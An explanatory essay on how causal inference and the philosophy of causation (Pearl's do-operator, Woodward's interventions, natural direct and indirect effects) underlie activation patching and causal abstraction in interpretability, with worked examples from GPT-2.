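# Causal inference and the philosophy of causation behind activation patching and causal abstraction

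## Localization claims and how they are tested

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from a run on another input, and observes the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the wider field, mechanistic interpretability, as the reverse engineering of neural networks into algorithms that a person can understand.

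Much of the theory behind such experiments came from other fields. Epidemiologists worked out how to split an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions a mathematical notation. Philosophers and computer scientists asked when a coarse causal description accurately summarizes a detailed one, a relation they call causal abstraction. Linguists had small formal models of meaning that could serve as the coarse description of a language model.

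A localization claim is the claim that a given behaviour depends on specified parts of a network and not on the rest. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from the question of what those parts compute. Someone can know that a behaviour depends on three particular components without knowing what they do.

### How a transformer computes

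Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Studies often use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read from it.

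GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of their transformed contents, and adds the result to the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the update at attention layer $i$ as

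$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream on entry and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer. The MLP layer then makes its own addition, working on each position separately through 3,072 nonlinear units, the neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalizing the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

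A forward pass is one complete computation from text to logits, and an activation is any number or vector computed along the way. Because every component adds to a shared sum, a head in layer 3 can affect the logits directly, indirectly by changing the input to a head in layer 9, or both ways. Deleting the layer 3 head shows only the combined effect of these routes.

### Ablation before 2020

The obvious way to test a localization claim was to delete the component, which researchers call ablation. They remove the component's information by replacing its activation with an uninformative value, then check what the model can no longer do.

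Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ablated attention heads in an English-to-French translation model by setting their outputs to zero. They measured the effect on the model's BLEU score, which reflects the overlap between machine and human translations, over a whole test set. The intact model scored 36.05. Its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of them, and in 4 of those cases the score rose. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

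When heads were pruned cumulatively, the translation model lost about 20 percent of them without noticeable harm, but its score fell sharply with further pruning. Removing several heads together can therefore do serious harm even if removing any one of them does not, so a list of single removals doesn't support a claim about "the rest" of a network. BLEU is also an average over translation in general, so removing a head that handles one rare construction could leave the score unchanged.

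The same problem arose in work on image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) clamped single units to a fixed value and measured the damage to performance across all classes, to test whether the units that respond selectively to one class are the ones a network needs. Mostly they were not. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks for the CIFAR-10 image set. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) scored accuracy class by class after the same kind of deletion and reports that individual units did matter, each for a few classes. On overall performance, single units were only slightly more important than random directions.

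These findings do not contradict each other, because the two studies used "important" to mean different things. In statistical terms, they had different estimands, where an estimand is the exact quantity a measurement should estimate. Both teams reported what they computed, but neither argued that this was the right quantity for drawing a conclusion about a unit's function.

The choice of replacement value was similarly loose. Morcos and colleagues tried zero and the unit's mean activation, found that the mean did more damage, and used zero from then on. Michel and colleagues also used zero. Wang and colleagues later objected that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. If two reasonable replacements give different importance scores, the score depends on both the component and the replacement.

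Then there is the matter of what could prove a localization claim wrong. Michel and colleagues did run significance tests on individual heads, so their numbers were not careless. But a test of whether one head matters is not a test of whether a named set of heads suffices. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who called existing localization work "often qualitative and ad-hoc", proposed that every claim should come with four items:

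- a graph of the network's computation, at a stated level of detail;
- a measure $\delta$ of how different two outputs are;
- the set of parts that the claim calls important;
- a distribution $D$ over pairs of inputs.

The test then runs the network on a base input $b$ while every unimportant part takes the value it has on a source input $s$. With $G(b)$ for the ordinary output and $G_H(b,s)$ for the output under this replacement, the average unexplained effect is

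$$\mathrm{AUE} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim D}\big[\,\delta\big(G(b),\,G_H(b,s)\big)\big].$$

A localization claim predicts that swapping the input along the paths it leaves out will have no effect on the model's behavior. In real networks the effect is almost never zero, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the effect of swapping the entire input and use the ratio to report the proportion that the claim explains. Their first account of how a two-layer model continues repeated phrases explained only 28.2 percent, and they had to revise it. Few earlier ablation studies were designed so that they could produce such a result.

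### The forward pass as a structural causal model

Giving a part of a network a value it would not otherwise have is an intervention, and Pearl's framework says exactly what that means. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the version that fits a network without randomness. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one function per variable, its mechanism, which computes its value from the others. A variable $Y$ is a direct cause of $X$ if changing $Y$ alone, with everything else fixed, can change what the mechanism of $X$ returns. When these dependencies form no loops, the equations have exactly one solution. (Models in epidemiology usually add random background variables, which stand for everything the scientist has not measured.)

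The do-operation, $do(X = x)$, deletes the mechanism of $X$, puts the constant $x$ in its place, leaves every other mechanism alone, and solves the equations again. A two-layer network with a residual stream, an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, shows that this is ordinary computation:

$$F_0 = f_0(X),\qquad A = X + F_0,\qquad F_1 = f_1(A),\qquad Y = A + F_1$$

Here $X$ is the input, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the layers, and $Y$ is the output. These four equations are both a structural causal model and the program that runs the network. Under $do(F_0 = c)$, $A$ becomes $X + c$ and the output becomes $X + c + f_1(X + c)$. The input keeps its value because interventions act only downstream. GPT-2 small is larger, but the same description applies. Its variables are the tokens, the outputs of heads and MLP layers at each position, the residual stream states and the logits. In code, a do-operation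 is a line that overwrites an array partway through the forward pass.

An epidemiologist has to argue for every arrow in a causal graph, but researchers studying a neural network already have its equations, because those equations are what they are studying. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can also measure and manipulate the network's variables with perfect precision. The difficulty is that the weights and activation functions, which give all the low-level causal facts, explain nothing to a human reader.

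There is also no single correct causal graph. A graph of the same computation can have one variable per layer, per head or per neuron, and a claim that holds at one level may have no clear meaning at another. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain that interpretability researchers often leave these basic causal units undefined.

### One patch, step by step

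The standard demonstration uses indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues set up for GPT-2 small. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

The usual outcome measure is the logit difference, $\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 generated prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49 percent, since much of the remainder goes to continuations such as "the" or "them". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for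 the same model on the task, probably because a correct answer there must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. The logit difference excludes those other tokens and so isolates the choice between the two names.

A patch needs a partner for the prompt. Take the sentence above as the source input. As the base input take "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The two differ in one word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the procedure as three runs:

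1. Run the network on the source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the base input again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream entering layer 5 at the position of the second "Mary", write in the stored vector from the source run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

In Pearl's notation, the third run computes the output on the base input under $do(Z = z_s)$, where $Z$ is the chosen activation and $z_s$ is its value on the source input. Analysts of mediation know the resulting change in the output as a natural indirect effect. To put it on a common scale, researchers divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

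$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used software library, does this on eight prompts of the same form. The logit difference averages 3.55 on the source prompts and −3.55 on the base prompts. These averages are exact opposites because both sets contain the same eight sentences, in swapped pairs. A patched run with a logit difference of 2.84 would therefore score 0.9, and a patch that changed nothing would score 0.

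The notebook repeats the patch at every layer and position. In the early layers, replacing the residual stream recovers nearly everything at the second name and almost nothing at any other position. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word, "to", and stays there.

Part of that pattern follows from the set-up. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that before layer 0 the prompts differ only at the second name, and that after the final layer the model's answer is read from the last position, so patching at either point must give full recovery. The experiment did find that the information moves from the second name to the last position without passing through the words in between, and that it does so within about two layers. Nanda also warns against inferring a particular computation from this result. Patching tracks the information about which name came second, but the pattern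 would be the same whether the network detects the repetition at the second name and passes on the result, or passes on the name and compares it later.

The choice of base input determines which components a patch can detect. Both prompts here are English, mention two people and call for a name, so components that handle those features behave alike in both runs and patching them has no effect. An ablation would disrupt those components too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this control the method's main advantage over ablation, and they list what different base prompts isolate for this task. The pair above changes both the correct name and its position in the opening clause. With "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the base, the correct name changes but still comes first, so patching no longer detects components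 that track only its position. Using a third name in the second clause removes the repetition that the task depends on. The prompt pair is therefore part of the estimand, and a patching result reported without it is incomplete.

### Who brought what

Activation patching has many names because several groups arrived at it in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

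Mueller and colleagues trace the turn to causal methods to scattered studies from 2017 to 2019 that forced neurons on or off, and then to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues that popularized the approach. That paper used mediation analysis, taken from Pearl and from epidemiology, to score the causal importance of neurons and attention heads. The TransformerLens notebook instead credits activation patching to a 2022 paper on factual recall by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, who called it causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda cite the 2020 work, which fits the dates better.

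Beginning with papers in 2020 and 2021, Atticus Geiger, the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard at Stanford first wrote down a small algorithm for a task, then used interchange interventions to check whether the network's internal states played the roles of the algorithm's variables. They treat localization as part of testing a hypothesis about what the network computes.

Redwood Research contributed path patching, which replaces an activation only along chosen paths through the network. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a generalization of the 2020 mediation work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned it into the test format above and matched it to a quantity Pearl had defined.

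The word "circuit" has a separate origin, in work that Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) and Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2021) described as reverse engineering and began without the vocabulary of causal inference. Bereska and Gavves name physics, neuroscience and systems biology as the fields that mechanistic interpretability draws on. Mueller and colleagues note that its researchers do not hold to the causal literature's definition of a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. The two lines of work soon overlapped. Nanda developed a fast approximation to activation patching at Anthropic, on a team with Olah and Elhage. *PatchLens* (November 2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, introduces patching in a single sentence as an application of causal mediation analysis.

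## Pearl's causal hierarchy in a network that can be rerun

A localization claim is a causal claim, and the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation fits patching best. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he proposes that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while certain other variables keep their values.

Older theories in this tradition tied causation to human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two of the best known, by Georg Henrik von Wright (1971) and by Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993), and argues that the notion of a free action cannot bear the weight they put on it. It is easy to see why. A doctor who freely decides to give a drug only to the fitter patients will find that patients on the drug do well, whether or not it works. Woodward leaves agents out and sets conditions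 on the intervention instead. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if

- I causes X to take its value;
- X stops depending on its usual causes while I operates;
- I affects Y only by way of X;
- I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

Critics call this circular, since it explains causes through interventions and interventions through causes. Woodward does not aim to reduce causation to anything else. He answers that testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge only about other relationships. For an activation, that knowledge comes from the program. Overwriting an array removes the influence of earlier layers on it, and the new value can affect the output only through later computations that read the array. Running the same prompt with and without the patch keeps every other cause of the output equal.

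All this holds when X is the array itself, but it may not hold when X is the model's information that a request is dangerous. Overwriting the vector that carries this information may also change what the model has stored about the request's topic or tone. If those changes also affect the output, the third condition fails. Philosophers of science call such an intervention fat-handed. An intervention on a concept can be fat-handed even when the edit to the array is exact.

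### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association, $P(y \mid x)$: how likely is $Y=y$ among the cases where $X=x$?
- Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$: how likely would $Y=y$ be if someone set $X$ to $x$?
- Counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$, how likely is it that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$?

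Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate all three levels of the hierarchy with an invented drug for a disease. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and physicians mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure.

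If every patient got the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if none did. But in the hospital records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated ones. The drug looks effective in the records because resistance affects both who gets treated and who survives, which makes it a confounder.

The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the untreated patients who died. Pearl's method has three steps. Abduction infers the hidden background from what happened. An untreated patient who died has only about a 2 percent chance of having been resistant. Action sets the treatment to "drug". Prediction solves the equations again with the inferred background. Since only resistant patients survive the drug, it would have saved about 2 percent of these patients. No trial could check this, because nobody can go back and give them the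 drug.

Pearl states in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this rule into the causal hierarchy theorem. They say that a level collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level ones. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has a collapse with probability zero.

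One of their examples shows how two models can agree on every experiment and still differ. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be fair coin flips, let $X = U_1$ record whether a patient took a treatment, and let $Y$ record recovery:

$$\text{Model A: } Y = U_2 \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } Y = \begin{cases} U_2 & \text{if } X = 1\\ 1 - U_2 & \text{if } X = 0\end{cases}$$

In both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, whether the data come from the records or from a randomized trial. But a patient who was treated and died would have died anyway under model A, while under model B that patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

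The theorem limits what researchers can infer from data when the mechanisms are hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the full model can compute every quantity at all three levels directly. They think getting the full model is hopeless in most practical settings, but researchers studying a neural network normally have it.

### What a second run can settle

A language model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next token. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that such a model is a function from prompt to output, so we can find out what it would have answered to a different prompt just by running it on that prompt.

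The same reasoning applies to activations. The abduction step requires no inference, because the only background is the prompt, which the researcher already has. The action step overwrites the activation, and the prediction step recomputes the later layers. Together these steps are a patched run, so a patched run on a single prompt answers a counterfactual question in Pearl's full sense.

In statistics, the fundamental problem of causal inference is that no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A network researcher can observe both cases by running the same prompt twice, once with an intervention and once without. Confounding is also easier to deal with. Two activations may rise and fall together because both depend on the same earlier layer. The researcher can overwrite one activation and see whether the other changes, whereas an epidemiologist would have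 to measure the common cause and adjust for it.

The hierarchy theorem still applies to anyone who keeps only averages. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests, and a patch reverses all 100 decisions. The model still refuses 50, so the average effect is zero, as it would be for a patch that did nothing. Models A and B differ in the same way. Keeping the result for each prompt solves this problem and requires no further experiment.

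Randomness in the output does bring back hidden noise. Above temperature zero, the network computes probabilities deterministically and then draws a token at random. Beckers shows with a two-valued example that different models of the hidden noise can fit the same output probabilities. Given that the network answered "yes" to one prompt, the probability that it would have answered "no" to another can be 0 under one model of the noise and 1 under another. Some researchers get a single answer by assuming a particular kind of sampling noise and holding it constant across both prompts. Beckers objects that this builds in a preference for answers close to the original. He would instead treat the draw as truly random, which makes the counterfactual a fresh sample from the network's output probabilities for the new prompt.

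Beckers considers changes to prompts, not activations, but the same difficulty would arise for a patch whose outcome is sampled text. Experiments that measure logits avoid it because the network computes logits before any token is sampled. Otherwise, the researcher can set the temperature to zero or record and reuse the random numbers.

### Refusal at three levels

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to refusal in chat models. These models decline some harmful requests, but a cleverly worded prompt can get them to comply, which is called jailbreaking.

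At the level of association, a researcher runs many prompts, records the activations at some layer, and trains a probe (a small classifier, often linear) to predict from them whether the model will refuse. High accuracy shows that the recorded activation $h$ contains information about refusal, so $p(\text{refusal} \mid h) \neq p(\text{refusal})$. The model may not use this information, because an earlier layer could encode, say, the topic of weapons and influence both $h$ and the refusal by separate routes.

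Two studies that Joshi and colleagues cite are evidence that this gap matters in practice. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) showed that probes can fit even randomly assigned labels, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between how easily a probe extracts a property and how much the property matters to the model's task.

An intervention replaces $h$ with a value $\tilde h$ on every prompt in a set, and the researcher compares the refusal rate under $do(h := \tilde h)$ with the ordinary rate. The difference is the average patching effect, and it is free of the confounding that a probe leaves in place. If the refusal rate rises from 20 to 70 percent, the patch caused the increase on those prompts. This doesn't show that the patched layer normally determines whether the model refuses.

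In the counterfactual version, the researcher takes one jailbroken prompt $x_0$ with which the model complied and asks whether the model would have refused had $h$ been $\tilde h$. To find out, the researcher reruns $x_0$ with the patch. If the model refuses, the counterfactual is true for this forward pass but need not hold for any other. If it still complies, the result is harder to interpret, because a backup component may have made up for the change. Counterfactual theories of causation have long had the same difficulty with redundant causes.

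Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often present evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. To measure this mismatch, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the level of both the method behind each claim and its wording. In 53.5 percent of the scored claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The figure falls to 47 percent if conventional phrases don't count as overclaims.

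That is a useful warning about wording, but the count combines mismatches of level with failures to establish uniqueness. The coding rules put the phrase "the circuit" at the counterfactual level because it suggests that no other circuit would do. But uniqueness doesn't concern what would have happened on one prompt, and Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that failing to establish it is not a mismatch of levels. The clearest cases are the 23 claims, about 12 percent, with a gap of two levels. Typically, these claims cite a probe result as showing that the model "encodes" something.

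### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems to contradict Geiger and colleagues, who contrast networks with weather, brains and economies and conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet the highest standard of experimental falsification.

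Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its layer 5 activation had taken the value it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the action step needed to answer this question. The abduction step, they say, also requires working out what else about the model's internal state led to "Paris", which takes a structural model that patching does not provide.

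This is mistaken for a network at temperature zero. The prompt and the weights determine the whole internal state, so none of it is unknown, and the forward pass is the structural model. The researcher can run the patch and see whether "Rome" comes out. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its coding rules list patching on a specific prompt as counterfactual evidence.

Their argument is much stronger when the variable is a human concept. Take the question "Would the model have refused if it had classed this request as harmful?" No variable in the forward pass has the value "harmful", so someone has to say which activations count as that value, and many different vectors may qualify. Suppose copying in a vector from a request about explosives makes the model refuse, while copying one from a request about tax fraud does not. The question then has no single answer until someone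 specifies which part of the vector stands for "harmful" and what should stay unchanged. The details the concept leaves out now serve as the hidden background, and abduction is no longer trivial.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a related theorem about high-level variables that are functions of low-level ones. Even if a high-level model agrees with the detailed one on every question at one level of Pearl's hierarchy, this almost never guarantees that they agree at the next level. "Almost never" again refers to models drawn at random. Trained networks are not random draws, so the theorem does not show that the guarantee fails for any particular network, but a researcher who relies on the guarantee has to justify it.

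The two groups are therefore mostly discussing different variables. Geiger and colleagues claim perfect measurement only for what they call microvariables, such as individual activations, and see getting from these to intelligible concepts as the problem to solve. Joshi and colleagues want evidence that a proposed concept corresponds to something in the activations, such as data in which sentiment changes while topic stays the same. They call this evidence supervision. Whether it picks out only one correspondence is a question of identifiability, which cannot be settled by exact reruns alone, however many are done.

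### Which prompts the result covers

Even for raw activations, a patch's average effect depends on the mix of prompts it is tested on. Suppose a patch restores refusal on 90 percent of plainly worded harmful requests but only 10 percent of requests disguised as role-play. In a test set with nine plain requests for every disguised one, the patch works 82 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it works 18 percent of the time.

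Joshi and colleagues connect this to transportability, the theory Pearl and Bareinboim developed for deciding when a causal effect found in one population will hold in another. A network is an easy case in one respect, because its weights are the same for every prompt, whereas a drug may work through different biology in different populations. A researcher who knows the effect within each type of prompt can reweight the results for a new mix, as in the example above.

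Reweighting requires that the test set contain every type of prompt that matters. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found in 2023 that edits to a model's stored facts can change its answers to unrelated prompts, a side effect that a test set without such prompts would miss. A researcher who thinks of these prompts can rerun the experiment on them in seconds. Jailbreaks are harder to cover in advance, because people write them to differ from the prompts the model's developers have tried.

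## Direct and indirect effects, and activation patching

Activation patching measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one part of a network. Epidemiologists study the same kind of question in people. For example, if smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure, they may want to know how much of the harm happens that way. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. The part of the effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

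Researchers commonly estimated the direct effect by comparing smokers with nonsmokers who had the same blood pressure. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this can give biased answers. Suppose a kidney disease raises both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack. Among people with high blood pressure, nonsmokers are more likely than smokers to have the disease, because smoking may explain the smokers' high blood pressure. Comparing these two groups makes smoking look safer than it is.

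Randomizing who smokes is not enough to separate the direct and indirect effects. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which observes each person both with and without the exposure at different times, cannot separate them without special assumptions. A trial that also randomizes a treatment blocking the mediator can separate them, but only if the exposure and the mediator never interact to cause disease.

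### Pearl's definitions

There was also no general definition of an indirect effect. A researcher can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator fixed while changing the treatment, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path. In linear models, the indirect effect can be calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. For other models, Pearl had himself written in 2000 that the indirect effect lacked operational meaning.

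He changed his mind a year later. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Let $A$ be 1 with the drug and 0 without it, let $M$ be aspirin intake, and let $Y$ be recovery. Write $M(a)$ for the aspirin a patient would take under treatment $a$, and $Y(a,m)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ with aspirin intake $m$. Averaging over patients gives three effects:

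- Controlled direct effect: $\mathrm{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$. Everyone takes the same amount of aspirin, $m$.
- Natural direct effect: $\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))]$. Each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- Natural indirect effect: $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$. Nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

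The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug they take no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches the drug causes needs the natural direct effect, because it predicts how well the drug would work if it no longer changed how much aspirin people take.

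### Why people are harder to study than networks

Randomizing both the drug and the aspirin is enough to estimate the controlled direct effect. The natural effects are harder to estimate because $Y(0,M(1))$ combines two conditions that no patient is ever in at once. A researcher would have to see how much aspirin a patient takes while on the drug, then observe the same patient with that much aspirin but without the drug.

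In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) describe the ideal experiment for measuring a direct effect, using smoking as an example. The experimenter first keeps people from smoking and records their blood pressure. The second step is to "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", make them smoke while holding their blood pressure at the recorded value, and see who has a heart attack. This step is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

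Pearl's way around this is an assumption. If $Y(1,m)$ is statistically independent of $M(0)$ for every $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y(1,m)]\;P(M(0)=m),$$

and ordinary experiments can estimate both factors on the right. But no experiment on smoking and blood pressure can test the assumption, because it relates a person's outcome as a smoker to the same person's blood pressure as a nonsmoker. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the assumption fails and the estimate is wrong, even though every prediction that such an experiment could check is correct.

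Robins and Richardson also discuss a defence in the style of Pearl, based on nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a nonsmoker's blood pressure but all the other effects of smoking, so their heart attack rate would be $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0))]$. Splitting the treatment into nicotine and the other toxins makes this quantity testable. They add a harder case in which nicotine acts on identical receptors in the neck and the heart, so blocking one effect without the other would take far-fetched engineering.

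In a network, an activation patch splits the treatment, and the researcher can return to the pre-intervention state by running another forward pass. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed to this advantage when they brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The independence assumption is unnecessary because the researcher can compute $Y(0,M(1))$ separately for every prompt.

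### A worked example

Take a model with $M = A$ and

$$Y = 2M + A + 3AM.$$

Read as a network, $A=0$ is the base input, $A=1$ is the source input, $M$ is one component's activation, and $Y$ is an output measure such as the logit difference. The input also reaches the output by routes that bypass the component, which is why $A$ appears in the formula for $Y$. There are four possible runs:

| Input | Activation from base input ($M=0$) | Activation from source input ($M=1$) |
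|---|---|---|
| Base ($A=0$) | 0 | 2 |
| Source ($A=1$) | 1 | 6 |

Two of these are ordinary runs, with outputs 0 and 6, so the total effect is 6. Running the source input with the activation held at its base value gives 1, so the natural direct effect is $1 - 0 = 1$. Running the base input with the source activation gives 2, so the natural indirect effect is $2 - 0 = 2$. This last run is an activation patch, so patching computes Pearl's natural indirect effect with the base input as the reference condition. Dividing this effect by the total effect gives the recovery score, which is one third here.

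The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, half of the total effect. The other 3 is the interaction effect, which comes from the term $3AM$. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here, going from $A=1$ to $A=0$ with $M$ held at 1 changes the output from 6 to 2, an effect of −4, so the total effect is $2-(-4)=6$. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

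### One name for two quantities

Researchers often call the input that the model answers correctly the clean input, and the other the corrupted input. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted input with a clean activation inserted, and noising means running it on the clean input with a corrupted activation inserted. If $A=1$ is the clean input in the example, denoising raises the output from 0 to 2, while noising lowers it from 6 to 1. The component therefore accounts for a third of the total effect under denoising and five sixths under noising.

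Both numbers have been called the natural indirect effect. Robins and Richardson report that Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the pure direct effect and renamed it the natural direct effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele kept "pure indirect effect" for the 2 in the example and used "natural indirect effect" for the 5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows VanderWeele's usage because noising is now the more common way to measure a component's importance.

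| Quantity | Example | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 2 | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | denoising |
| $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 5 | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | natural indirect effect | noising |

VanderWeele's convention has the advantage that the natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, here $1+5=6$, because the indirect effect includes the interaction. Applied epidemiology uses this convention too. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, which studies whether smoking causes strokes partly by widening small veins, counts the interaction that runs through the mediator as part of the natural indirect effect.

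Readers of interpretability papers are safest ignoring the name and checking which input the network ran on. The labels "clean" and "corrupted" don't always help, because in many experiments both inputs are ordinary sentences.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

The experiments of Vig and colleagues are an example. They wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry its associations between occupations and gender. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which is 3.1 percent over 22.4 percent, or 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. For the indirect effect they keep "nurse" in the prompt and give a mediator $z$ the value it has when the word is "man":

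$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right].$$

Here $u$ ranges over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. For occupations stereotyped as male, the replacement word is "woman" and the ratio is inverted.

The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. But it measures more than bias, because a model with no stereotype about nurses should still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If the model's ratio for "nurse" were exactly 1, the total effect in this example would still be about 12. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore be carrying the stereotype about nurses or just the meaning of "man".

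The first mediators Vig and colleagues tested were what they called neurons, meaning the 768 coordinates of the vector at each layer, at the position of the occupation word, rather than units inside an MLP layer. Patching 4 percent of these coordinates was enough to match the effect of patching them all, and more than half of that 4 percent came from the word embedding and the first layer. They took this as evidence that gender bias is sparse. But the two prompts differ only in the occupation word, so patching its whole embedding must reproduce the total effect. The embedding makes up one thirteenth of the coordinates, or 7.7 percent, and 4 percent is not dramatically fewer.

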